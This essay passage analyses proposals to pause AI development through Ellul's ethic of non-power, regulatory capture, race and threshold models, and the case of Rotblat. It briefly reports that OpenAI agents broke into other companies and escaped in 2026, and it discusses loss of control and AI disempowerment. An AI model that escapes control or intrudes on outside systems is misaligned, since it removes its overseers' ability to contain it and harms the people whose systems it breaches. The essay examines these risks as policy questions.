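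These protections make sense within a country that has independent courts. An international body that could inspect every room containing nine advanced chips would be much harder to hold to account, and its inspectors would visit universities and hospitals as well as AI companies. The danger of concentrated control is therefore a stronger objection to the strictest form of prohibition than to milder ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that people can recover from a bad inspectorate but not from extinction, and this argument holds if those are the only choices.

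### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, which occurs when an industry gets the rules written for its own benefit. He says risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that companies adapting small models for their own use cannot.

The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law to "form a cartel". The suspicion is reasonable, because competitors who agree to slow down together can save money at their customers' expense, and Amodei himself says some forms of coordination would face legal obstacles without government support. Skeptics in Scientific American also pointed out that an earlier Anthropic call for a pause came days after the company filed to go public.

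The danger could still be real. A company can profit from a rule that people need anyway, as smoke alarm makers do from laws that require alarms. Amodei's capability thresholds would also mostly restrict companies with frontier models, including his own, so they should have little effect on a firm that adapts a small model to sort invoices.

But some small models may be dangerous. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. If lawmakers exempt small models, that danger remains, but Sacks has a point about the cost of including them. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by having models of every size tested for dangerous capabilities and paying for small companies' tests.

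The length of the waiting period is a simple test of whether Anthropic has captured the law. If Congress sets it at 14 days, Anthropic won't have to change what it already does. A 60-day period would make the company wait more than four times as long as it now chooses to, and wouldn't burden a startup that never trains a frontier model.

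## Where non-power and an AI pause agree and conflict

Ellul would probably have objected even to an act of Congress that slowed AI down without favoring any company, although he shared two beliefs with the people who want such a law.

Non-power and an AI pause both rest on the view that people don't have to build whatever they can. The 2023 letter asked whether we should automate all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might replace us. Ellul complained that nobody had asked this kind of question about the atomic bomb. He knew that anyone who did would look like a reactionary, and Greenhalgh quotes his reply that such doubt is "perhaps the sole revolutionary attitude" still possible.

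They also agree that people should hold back when they don't know what a technology will do. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul says that modern problems develop so quickly that people use each remedy as soon as they find it, with no time to measure its repercussions. Audrey Vandenbroeck's *Société technicienne*, which compares Ellul with the German-American theologian Paul Tillich, places this passage just before discussing the letter. A pause would give people that time. But Ellul adds that the repercussions are usually unimaginable, so he would not have expected six months of study to reveal most of them.

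Beyond these two beliefs, the positions differ on every point in the table.

| | Non-power | AI pause |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for holding back | Jesus gave up power that did not serve life or love | More capable AI could do severe harm |
| What people hold back | Any power, from driving fast to developing an invention | Training or releasing AI above some level of capability |
| How long | No set end, since each person keeps having to choose | Until a date, or until developers meet stated conditions |
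| Who decides | Each person, answering to God | Companies, governments or an international body |
| What counts as success | Someone leaves a power unused for the right reason | AI does less harm than it would have done |

Most of the other differences between non-power and an AI pause follow from their different reasons for holding back. The reason for a pause is a danger. Ellul's reason would still hold after that danger had passed, and it also applies to many things that never endangered anyone.

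Ellul's view of technique also makes AI a rather small target. In a conference essay, he argued that technique as a whole has outgrown human control even if people can govern individual technologies, according to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*. A perfectly enforced ban on superintelligence would govern only one technology and leave other techniques in place, such as doctors' practices timing their patients.

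Nolen Gertz, a philosopher at the University of Twente, concluded from this in Commonweal in September 2023 that people should worry less about AI than about technique. He argued that as long as they value finishing tasks efficiently above everything else, they will see AI as inevitable and desirable. This is a good reason to expect a pause to be unpopular with the people it delays. But if AI might kill everyone, his advice gets the priorities wrong, because people must survive to improve their values.

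### What Ellul allowed against the state

A binding pause needs inspectors who can find out what companies are training, and penalties for companies that cheat. A company that stops only because it fears the penalty is not practicing non-power. Voters who supported the law might be practicing it, if their country could build superintelligence and they chose to forbid it. But they would also be using the power of the state to impose that choice on the people they outvoted.

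Ellul distrusted that power partly on biblical grounds. His main text was 1 Samuel 8, in which the Israelites ask for a king and Samuel warns them that a king will take their sons for his army and a tenth of their grain. Ellul insists that the Old Testament always treats Gentile governments as illegitimate. Bauman (2010) objects that it does not address whether they are legitimate, and that the concept of political legitimacy is itself largely foreign to that period. If Bauman is right, a Christian could admire Jesus for giving up power and still vote for an AI law.

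In *Anarchy & Christianity*, Ellul rules out violence and says that anarchists should not vote or form a party. He recommends conscientious objection to taxes, vaccination and compulsory schooling as well as military service, and hopes that people will build new institutions from the bottom up. An issue of the Ellul Forum on his politics (IJES, 2006) quotes him as wanting people to oppose the state so that independent bodies could emerge, rather than to force a decision from it. Most campaigners for an AI pause do want to force a decision from the state.

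In his shorter piece *Anarchism and Christianity*, Ellul gives his reason for refusing power: "Every concession to power permits the totality of power to rush in." He had no hope of destroying power completely, but he thought that by refusing it, people could keep a crack open in it and go on breathing free air.

Ellul's warning is exaggerated. Health inspectors can enter any restaurant kitchen, and their powers have not spread to the rest of the town. This arrangement is safe because everyone knows what the inspectors are looking for and where. Inspectors looking for AI training could claim a reason to examine almost any large computer, so the warning applies better to them than to health inspectors.

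A drawback of his position is that if nobody enforces a pause, the companies keep their power, and people who never agreed to live with superintelligence have to hope that the companies will restrain themselves. Ellul condemned domination by anyone, so he could not have been content with this. But he left the people at risk with only refusal and organization to protect them, and most of them have no part in building AI, so they cannot refuse to build it.

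Ellul might have joined a different kind of campaign. On the Aquitaine coast he pressed a state agency to drop its own project. That looks like forcing a decision from the state, but he wanted the state to do less. People could similarly ask a government to stop buying AI for its army or subsidizing data centers, which wouldn't require anyone to inspect private computers. This would slow AI somewhat, but it wouldn't stop a company with enough money of its own.

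Even a government willing to enforce a pause would need help from the people it was regulating. Gertz, following Ellul, says that politicians cannot judge technology without advice from those who understand it, so Congress comes to depend on industry insiders and lobbyists. Amodei's plan fits this description because he heads a leading AI company. A government could hire its own engineers, though Ellul would say this only gives some technicians authority over others. Gertz also reports Ellul's belief that very few technicians want political power, but this is harder to accept now that the heads of AI companies are outlining legislation.

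Deciding when to lift a pause raises the same difficulty. The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its ban until there is a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe. The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* asks which studies will settle such a consensus and "Who anoints the experts?" Amistics, a word derived from the Amish, means the way a community chooses which technologies to let in. According to the essay, most people now do this backward, letting technology develop unguided and working out the ethics afterward. The Statement's signatories avoid that mistake by wanting public consent before anyone builds superintelligence, but they still rely on experts to say when it is safe.

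### Whether a pause is itself technique

Gabriel Azaïs, in *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, thinks a pause would not even be a step in the right direction. He groups the moratoriums proposed in 2023 with European and American legislation and with alignment research, and says all three only aim to "integrate artificial intelligence". In his view, rules and tests make AI legal and normal, so people get used to it. He also finds it absurd to make machines increasingly autonomous and then try to control them with a jumble of codes and laws.

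A pause that ends when a model passes certain tests fits Ellul's definition of technique. Experts divide the danger into parts they can measure, set a threshold for each part, and look for the most reliable way to stay below it. If they succeed, development resumes with fewer accidents. Some supporters of pacing recommend it as the faster route to advanced AI.

The description fits some proposals better than others. Amodei wants companies to keep building frontier models, so his waiting period is a way of integrating AI. The description fits the Statement less well, because the Statement also requires public support, and voters may refuse for reasons that no laboratory can test. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop superintelligence for as long as it takes, so they don't seem to be trying to get people used to it.

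Restraint based on measurement is still restraint. Suppose a town counts the accidents outside a school, sets a limit of 20 miles an hour and puts up a camera. The town has used technique at every step, and the cars go more slowly. When OpenAI stopped training its newest models in September 2026, it left a power unused for a while, although it did so to repair its safeguards. Ellul lets people use technique as a means, so he can hardly object to testing as such.

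Azaïs's objection is more convincing about what happens after the tests. A team that has spent a year getting its model below every threshold will find it very hard to say why it should still wait. Passing was supposed to mean only that the model was safe enough to release, but now it looks like a reason to release it, and the team is back to following Gabor's law, with the test results as justification. The tests also influence which harms people look for. Evaluators can check whether a model helps someone make a virus, but they are unlikely to check whether a class that uses it stops arguing about history.

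Azaïs also objects to how people argue for a pause. He cites Ellul's observation that frightening science fiction makes real technology seem acceptable, because it looks nothing like the fictional monster. Azaïs thinks warnings about superintelligence have the same effect, because while people worry about machines that might rise up, they don't notice that AI already treats thinking and speaking as sets of tasks and teaches people to behave like machines.

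That may be true of some readers, but the 2023 letter also raised other concerns. Of its questions, Azaïs quotes only the one about nonhuman minds. Vandenbroeck also quotes those about propaganda and fulfilling jobs, which concern harms much closer to the ones he describes. He also treats the loss of control mainly as a myth, tied to the idea of a machine becoming conscious. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in 2026 did not have to be conscious to do it, so people who fear losing control are no longer relying on science fiction.

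### Three readers who disagree about the same failure

Vandenbroeck calls the 2023 letter a striking appeal but notes that nothing came of it, as Tillich and Ellul could no doubt have predicted. She quotes Tillich's remark that nobody can change the situation just by declaring "Let's stop producing!", and that telling scientists to stop their research is equally hopeless. She presents the letter as a good impulse that was too weak to achieve its aim.

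A six-month pause at every laboratory would not have satisfied Azaïs. The engineers would have spent the time making AI acceptable, and everyone would still have believed that technique can do anything. He thinks the only real choice people have about AI is whether to treat technique as sacred.

Gertz does not mention the letter, but his reading of Ellul makes its failure seem less inevitable than Vandenbroeck suggests. Gertz argues that Ellul was pessimistic because he knew human decisions drive technological progress, and that he was challenging people to make different ones. This is his reply to the common criticism that Ellul was a determinist who thought people were powerless to stop technology. On Gertz's reading, a pause could be worth having, provided it came from a change in what people value.

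OpenAI's decisions in 2026 give some support to each of Gertz, Vandenbroeck and Azaïs. A leading company did stop, which is easier to explain if Gertz is right about human decisions. But it stopped after its own agents escaped, not because anyone had appealed to it, which is consistent with Vandenbroeck's low opinion of appeals. It used the time to make its models fit to continue, much as Azaïs would expect.

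Their remedies differ as well. Gertz says that Ellul saw three ways out of the technical world: a nuclear war, an intervention by God, or people waking up to the reality they have made. Gertz hopes for the last. Azaïs wants people to stop treating technique as sacred, but admits that what this would mean remains to be determined. Vandenbroeck is the most practical, suggesting contemplation, prayer, slowness and relationships, which are inefficient by definition. Anyone could start on these tomorrow, but a laboratory's staff could pray together every day and still train AI models.

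### Judging restraint by its results

When Vandenbroeck says that nothing came of the letter, she is judging it as its signatories would. They wanted laboratories to stop, and the laboratories carried on. By Ellul's standard, a researcher who signed the letter would have succeeded if she stopped her own work and failed if she went on building, regardless of whether the letter persuaded anyone else.

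Supporters of a pause cannot adopt Ellul's contempt for success, which would be a bad principle for a government deciding what other people must go without. They ask millions of people to wait for medicines that AI might discover, and they owe those people some evidence that the wait will do good. If someone showed that a pause would make disaster more likely, for example by letting a more reckless developer take the lead, supporters should drop the proposal.

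The disagreement is narrower than it looks, however, because Ellul does care about consequences. Rognon's main example of non-power is declining innovations whose effects are uncertain, which makes no sense unless the effects matter. Ellul's objection is to making a refusal depend on whether it works. A chemist may refuse to develop a nerve gas because it would kill people, without believing that her refusal will keep the gas from existing.

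So a person can use both standards for different decisions. An engineer might refuse to train a certain model whatever her competitors do, and also campaign for a pause because she thinks it would save lives. If she later learned that the pause would not work, she should stop campaigning for it, but she would still have no reason to train the model.

Ellul would warn her that the two are hard to keep apart. He thought non-violent movements fell into crisis because they had justified non-violence by its success, and a pause movement could fall into crisis for the same reason. Someone who stops training only because a general pause would reduce the danger has a reason to start again once it's clear that nobody else will stop. But a company can call for a pause while still building without being dishonest. It may believe that stopping is worthwhile only if everyone does it, which is a belief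 about results.

### When the model passes every test

Suppose a laboratory has built its most capable model yet. The waiting period is over, and outside evaluators agree that the model won't help anyone make a virus, stays inside its test environment and doesn't deceive its users. A hospital wants to use it to look for a treatment for a rare muscle disease in children. A chain of nursing homes wants it to talk to residents who can't sleep, so that each home could employ one night aide instead of two.

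Most supporters of a pause would now let the laboratory go ahead. Under Amodei's rules, it could sell the model to both customers and start using it to build the next one. The signatories of the 2023 letter also wanted confidence that the effects would be positive, which safety tests alone don't provide. The Statement's signatories would ask for public consent if the model were superintelligent, but their ban doesn't cover other models. Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt the tests, because they think nobody can yet know what goals a trained system has. But they are objecting to the evidence, and if better tests answered that objection, they would have no reason left to stop the laboratory.

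Ellul would say that the tests don't answer the main question, which is whether using this model is good. They deal with use and control, which he called "secondary" questions when he wrote about the atomic bomb. The laboratory's director still has to decide that, and she isn't obliged to release the model because of the tests or to withhold it because of non-power. In the passage on the bomb, Ellul says that people need to know why they refuse to bow before a fact, so disliking new things would not be enough.

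The director could apply Ellul's test of whether an act serves life and love or only power. Looking for the children's treatment clearly serves life. The nursing homes are harder to judge. A woman awake at three in the morning may well prefer a machine to nobody, but the chain wants the machine because it costs less than the aide. The director might license the model to the hospital but not to the nursing homes, even though the chain had followed every rule.

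Ellul would not accept that she had kept only the good effects, because he believed good and bad effects come together. A model good enough to find the treatment may also put some of the hospital's researchers out of work. Under his ethics, she would also have to ask whether to train a larger model at all, whereas the pause rules determine only when she may begin.

If the new model were a superintelligence, she would have a further reason to refuse. Azaïs argues that a technique is an operation people carry out to get a result, so a truly autonomous AI would no longer be a technique, which is the "end of technics" in his title. Ellul wants people to treat technique as a means, and nobody can do that with something that chooses its own ends. People would be living under its power even if it passed every safety test and was kind to them.

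With the model she has, the director can follow Ellul only by relying on her own judgment, which is a serious weakness when other people depend on the result. If she had turned down the hospital, the children's parents would have had no rule to appeal to. Under a pause with published conditions, the parents could show that the model had met the conditions and ask why the laboratory was still waiting. Those conditions would not help the second night aide, because none of them concern her.

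## How one refusal could change a competitive system

The laboratory director can decide not to train a larger model, but she can't stop another laboratory from training it. Her engineers have even less control, since she can replace any who refuse. Ellul thought that everyone in a technical society was in much the same position. In his foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society*, he does not deny that people act for themselves or have some inner freedom, but he holds that their acts are not visible at the most general level of analysis and at present have no influence on social, political or economic mechanisms. He considers technique a collective reality that exists independently of individuals.

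This limits what Ellul can promise people who follow his ethic. Ferraz presents non-power as a way of overcoming technocracy, the dominance of technical thinking over human life. He therefore needs to explain how individual refusals, such as one doctor's decision to leave her timing program off, could combine to change the system, but according to Ellul's sociology they don't combine in this way.

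In the foreword, Ellul allows that his forecast would fail if a growing number of people fully recognized the threat and decided to assert their freedom. He doesn't say how many people that would take, or how one person's decision could spread to others. DeMeulemeester (1997), in *Freedom and Determinism in the Work of Jacques Ellul*, argues that for Ellul people cannot start such a revolution by deciding to. It comes to them as a change in how they see the world, rather like a conversion, although it can begin when someone makes a sympathetic effort to understand another person's words. An engineer who explains her refusal might therefore change a colleague's mind, but neither of them could plan on it.

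Ellul did not think doubts about the result excused anyone from acting. In a passage that Autonomies quotes, he agrees that only a global revolution would do more than change the government. But he rejects the conclusion that people should do nothing in the meantime, "As if the only mode of action were political!" He recommends conscientious objection but doesn't explain how it could change a competitive system. Some simple models help explain how it could.

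### What one worker's refusal removes

According to the replacement argument, refusing a task changes little because someone else will do it. Suppose an engineer would contribute an amount v to a project. If she refuses, her employer finds a substitute with probability r, and the substitute is q times as effective. On average the project then gets rqv instead of v, so her refusal removes v(1 − rq).

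If the employer has a 95 percent chance of replacing her and the substitute is 90 percent as effective, rq is 0.855, and her refusal removes 14.5 percent of v. The replacement argument is therefore mostly, but not entirely, right about her. How much that 14.5 percent matters depends on v. If she is one of 200 equally useful engineers, v is half a percent of the work, and her refusal removes about 0.07 percent of the total.

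The number r can also represent delay. An employer who always fills a vacancy but takes three months to do it loses 5 percent of a job that would have lasted five years, so r is 0.95. The answer can also be negative. If her substitute is 10 percent better than she is, rq is 1.045, and the project gains from her refusal. This may happen when an engineer refuses work she isn't very good at.

The formula covers one project, and the effect on the whole field may be larger or smaller. If the engineer's substitute comes from a rival laboratory, that laboratory has to replace him, and so on until somebody joins from outside the field. The field has then replaced an experienced engineer with a newcomer, so q should be lower for the field than for her old employer. But if she takes a job with the rival, the field may lose nothing. The formula also does not settle whether it is wrong to do harm that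 someone else would have done anyway.

When several people refuse, r and q change. Suppose a project has ten specialist posts, and only five other people in the world could fill one. The employer can replace the first five specialists who leave at once and lose nothing. After that nobody is left to hire, so each further departure leaves a post empty, and if all ten leave, the project loses half its specialists. Each of the first five could truthfully say that leaving made no difference to the work, but the sixth departure leaves a gap only because they left first.

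### When everyone has to refrain

Even if a laboratory loses its whole staff, others can continue the work. If any one of ten laboratories could build a dangerous system on its own, nine refusals don't prevent it. Suppose each of n independent actors goes ahead with probability p. They all refrain with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If ten actors each have only a 10 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 65 percent.

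If one of the ten rules the project out for good, the figure falls only to 61 percent. To bring it below 20 percent, eight would have to rule the project out, or all ten would each have to cut their chance of going ahead to about 2 percent.

This arithmetic explains much of the appeal of Gabor's law. If each of fifty actors has a 10 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is more than 99 percent. Whatever can be done will almost certainly be done, even if nobody thinks efficiency is sacred and nearly everyone refuses.

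The formula depends on the actors being independent, but AI laboratories are not, because they read the same research and hire each other's staff. If they all relied on the same evidence and always reached the same decision, the chance that any of them went ahead would be 10 percent instead of 65 percent. This lower risk is a reason to share evidence of danger widely.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why somebody may go ahead with a harmful project even when everyone means well. They imagine several agents who each want only the common good and will undertake a project only if they think it does more good than harm. Each estimates the project's value with some random error. If the project is harmful, the agent who most overestimates its value may still go ahead, whatever the others think. Bostrom and his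 coauthors call this the unilateralist's curse.

One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia before 1859, but Austin was the one who imported a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse becomes more serious as the group grows. Suppose a project's harm equals the typical error in people's estimates (one standard deviation), and those errors follow a bell curve. A single agent would wrongly undertake the project about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so rises to about 50 percent with four agents and 58 percent with five, even though none of them has become greedier or more careless.

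To counter this, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They could pool their evidence or take a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each can ask what it would mean if everyone else had decided against the project. In one version of the model, an agent who would otherwise act on any estimate of the project's value above zero should act only if the estimate reaches 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four.

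Bostrom and his coauthors suggest a vote among those capable of undertaking the project, but they recognize that this leaves out people who never developed the capability because they judged the project harmful. Declining to acquire a power is a large part of Ellul's ethic, so his followers would lose their votes by following it, and the remaining voters would be too favorable to the project. A vote among everyone the project affects would avoid this problem. Bostrom and his coauthors mention that option but don't settle on it.

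### What happens to a race when one team leaves

The unilateralist's curse leaves out companies' desire to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

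A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The three researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

In the simplest case nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes more likely to win, but its victory also becomes more dangerous. These effects balance when s equals μ/(en), or at full precautions if that number is above 1. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero when teams take full precautions. With μ set to 1, the formula gives these risks:

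| Number of teams | Risk with high enmity (e = 1) | Risk with moderate enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |

If one of five hostile teams leaves the race, the risk falls from 80 to 75 percent, because the remaining four have less reason to cut corners. Halving the enmity among all five lowers the risk to 60 percent, which is less than the risk with only three hostile teams. A company that wants to make the race safer may do more by improving relations among its rivals than by leaving.

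Leaving can also make the race more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', and capability matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams reduce the risk. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from about 2 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is always safest when no team knows anyone's capability. With two hostile teams and μ at 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent once each team learns how capable it is. The result is awkward for companies that publish their models' test scores. It doesn't count against inspections to verify a pause, because the race model contains no agreements for inspectors to check.

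The model also treats all teams as equally careful by temperament, so it leaves out the risk that the most careful team drops out and a more reckless one wins.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two players to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental tasks. If a player believes its rival is less careful, expecting a worse disaster gives it a stronger incentive to move first, even if its own safety work is inadequate.

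This is almost the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, although the paper calls it that. Bostrom and his coauthors were describing how the most optimistic person comes to act. Amodei, who fears both AI itself and an authoritarian lead in it, resembles the worried player in the newer model. If one careful company stopped, another might race harder because it would be the only careful one left to beat a reckless rival.

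### How one refusal can set off others

In all these models one refusal does little, and it may do harm. But in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) describes situations in which one person can change the whole outcome. He defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group that person would have to see join first. Thresholds vary because people differ in how much they want to riot and how much they fear arrest, which becomes less likely as the riot grows.

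Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so nobody joins.

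The same reasoning applies to refusals. Suppose 100 engineers are deciding whether to refuse to work on a model. The first to refuse may lose her job, while the fiftieth is fairly safe, so most of them wait to see what the others do. Someone who follows Ellul doesn't make her refusal depend on its success, so her threshold is 0.

Threshold models are probably the best way to connect Ellul's ethic with social change. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everyone wants to act and has a threshold of 1, meaning that each person would join as soon as one other person acted, but nobody goes first. People who refuse only when refusing will be effective can easily end up in such a group. If one person refused without asking whether it would work, all the others would join.

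But the person who starts may fail through no fault of her own. The window-breaker does the same thing in both of Granovetter's crowds, and a riot follows only if someone is willing to be second. An engineer who would have waited for two colleagues to refuse but decides to follow one may therefore matter as much as the engineer who refused first.

She might never find out because, as Granovetter notes, such a small change would seem too trivial for anyone to name as the cause. This supports Ellul's claim that individual acts don't show up in a general analysis of society, but it undermines his further claim that they have no influence, since an act can be decisive without a sociologist noticing it. Granovetter takes people's thresholds as given, but the change of awareness that DeMeulemeester finds in Ellul would be one way to lower them.

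Chance and friendship also affect the outcome. If crowds of 100 gathered at random from a city with the same even spread of thresholds, 37 percent of them would contain nobody willing to start. Another 14 percent would have exactly one such person but nobody who would join after seeing one person riot. About half the crowds would therefore produce no rioters or only one. People may also pay more attention to their friends. If someone who needs to see half the crowd join counted each of her 20 friends twice, she would join when only 48 of the 100 were rioting, provided those 48 included 15 of her friends.

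Large groups are less fragile than Granovetter's example suggests, because real people do not follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups with an average threshold of 25 percent and a spread that Granovetter had identified as a critical point. When members followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups of 100 reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. When members occasionally acted early or late, with an average error rate of 3 percent, every group reached full participation, because someone would join early by mistake and raise participation to the next person's threshold.

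Groups of ten remained unpredictable, which suggests that a single person could decide the outcome among the heads of ten companies. One person's exact threshold seems to matter little in a profession with thousands of members, where general willingness to refuse matters more.

### Testing the tipping point

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea of a critical mass with 194 people recruited online and split into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

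The researchers then added people instructed to keep using a different name, whatever the others did. They ran five trials, each with one group in which this committed minority made up less than 25 percent and one in which it made up 25 percent or more. The smaller minorities all failed, with an average of only 6 percent of the other members using the new name at the end. In the groups with larger minorities, between 72 and 100 percent of the others adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent. In one trial, the minority that succeeded had just one more person than the one that failed.

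That last result is the most encouraging for someone who refuses alone, although she would still have needed the rest of the committed minority. Centola and colleagues warn that 25 percent is not a universal figure. Their participants had no attachment to the name they had chosen, and their careers didn't depend on it. The researchers calculated that a committed minority would need to be only slightly larger if people were biased toward the established choice. But they made sure that the minority never gave up, which the organizer of a real campaign can't guarantee.

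*Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* (2021) examined how individuals respond while a convention is changing. In the experiment, 148 people in 20 small groups chose repeatedly between two options, and after each round they saw what proportion of their group had chosen each one. The researchers used the results to build a model in which people tend both to repeat their last choice and to move toward whichever option is gaining support. If the model is right, the trend in refusals matters as well as their number, so ten refusals this month might persuade more people if there were two last month than if there were fifteen.

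Neither experiment seriously penalized people for moving first. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that going first often means losing something, even when people share reasons to change. An engineer who loses her salary gives up much more than a volunteer who types the wrong name and misses a small payment.

### Whether AI companies behave like a crowd

In a riot, and in the naming experiment, joining becomes more attractive as more people join. For AI companies, stopping may become less attractive as more companies stop. Suppose ten companies split a $100 billion market equally, so each gets $10 billion. If eight of them stop, the other two get $50 billion each, and if one of those also stops, the last gets all $100 billion. A company that had promised to stop after the other nine would therefore have the most to gain from breaking its promise just when it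 was due to keep it.

The race model therefore fits competition between companies better than the threshold model does. Restraint could still help, since fewer competitors can mean less pressure to cut corners. The companies' beliefs also matter. By Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, the $50 billion would not tempt a company that thought finishing would kill it.

The threshold model fits the engineers inside a company much better. As more of them refuse, their employer finds it harder to punish or replace them, so refusing becomes safer and more effective. The model also fits public support for a legal restriction, because politicians are more willing to back one when many others already do.

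A cascade of refusals could therefore stop one company without spreading to others. Once its engineers had left, the company's rivals would have one fewer competitor and more customers. To slow AI as a whole, the refusals would have to spread to the rivals' staff or lead a government to restrain all the companies at once. Friendships between engineers at different companies might help refusals spread, if people give more weight to their friends' refusals than to strangers'. AI workers at different companies did sign the July 2026 statement, but signing it did not commit anyone to refuse work.

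### When one refusal is most likely to matter

One person's refusal is most likely to change the outcome if she has a scarce skill, controls a bottleneck, sends a credible signal or coordinates with other people.

Scarcity lowers both r and q. If an employer has only a 30 percent chance of replacing a specialist, and the substitute would be half as effective, her refusal removes 85 percent of her contribution, nearly six times as much as in the earlier example. But scarcity may not last, because other people learn the skill and she may already have written down most of what she knows. AI might also do part of her work, as it already does at Anthropic, so a laboratory may not need another person to replace her.

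A security officer who must approve a training run is at a bottleneck, a step that the project can't avoid. She has far more influence than one of 200 engineers, provided the company can't find another officer to sign. Her refusal is a veto, and Bostrom and his coauthors regard mistaken vetoes as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If ten people must all approve a good project, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, they will block it 65 percent of the time. She should therefore ask whether she is just the most pessimistic of the people who must approve the run.

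Their principle shouldn't settle the matter for the officer, though. They acknowledge that it seems to imply Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study of the Vietnam War, since most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. They suggest counting the views of outsiders as well. The officer could likewise consider what people outside the company would say if they knew what she knew.

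Other people can also learn from a refusal. If an engineer gives up a large salary over a danger she has seen at work, people have more reason to believe her than if she had only signed a letter. A company's refusal is more credible if it is hard to reverse. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes such steps as commitment devices and compares the strongest to burning one's boats. A company that has sold its data centers, for example, could not resume work as quickly as one that has only announced a halt.

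The signal may backfire, however. In the two-player race, evidence of danger makes a worried player move faster if it distrusts its rival. A company that stops should therefore try to show others that it really has stopped, not only that it is frightened.

Coordination helps people avoid making sacrifices for a refusal that achieves nothing. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) models a movement whose members would be more likely to win if they united. Uniting requires a sacrifice from each member, and any member can veto it. A member will agree only if the better chance of winning is worth more to her than what she sacrifices, so one reluctant member can keep everyone divided.

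A conditional pledge can avoid the veto if it doesn't require every member to sign. The ten specialists could each promise to leave on the same day once eight of them had signed. Nobody would have to leave first, and with only five substitutes available, the project would have three empty posts. If only six signed, everyone would stay.

A specialist who follows Ellul might be unwilling to make her refusal depend on seven other signatures. She could leave at once, and her employer would replace her with one of the five substitutes. But if seven of her colleagues later left together, only four substitutes would remain, so three posts would still be empty unless the employer had trained someone else in the meantime.

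## What happened when scientists and AI workers refused

Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb. He left alone, and his colleagues finished the bomb. Later refusals involved a whole scientific field, thousands of Google employees and an AI company. None of these later refusals ended the work people objected to, but two changed the rules for it, at least for some years.

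### One physicist leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat (1908–2005) was a Polish physicist who joined the Manhattan Project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb of his own. He had never liked the work, and the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* quotes him as saying that using his knowledge to make such a weapon was "abhorrent to me".

In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his essay on leaving the project, Rotblat describes his shock in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had given up their bomb program. Rotblat no longer had a reason to be at Los Alamos, so he asked to go home to Britain.

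The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then produced a thick dossier describing Rotblat as a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact met someone in Santa Fe on a private matter, with his superior's permission but against a security rule. The agents had added invented conversations with dates, which he could easily disprove. The chief admitted that the dossier was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, left behind in Poland. He lost a box with all his research notes on the way to New York and sailed on Christmas Eve 1944.

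The Manhattan Project tested its first bomb less than seven months after Joseph Rotblat left, and the United States dropped two on Japan the following month. Rotblat was one of a great many scientists on the project, so the argument that someone else will do the work if you refuse is about as strong in his case as it ever gets.

The secrecy also meant that his example could not influence his colleagues. Some of them agreed that the work should stop once Germany was out of the race, but they feared for their careers. They might have followed him if they had known his real reason for leaving, but all they knew was that he had left because he was worried about his wife.

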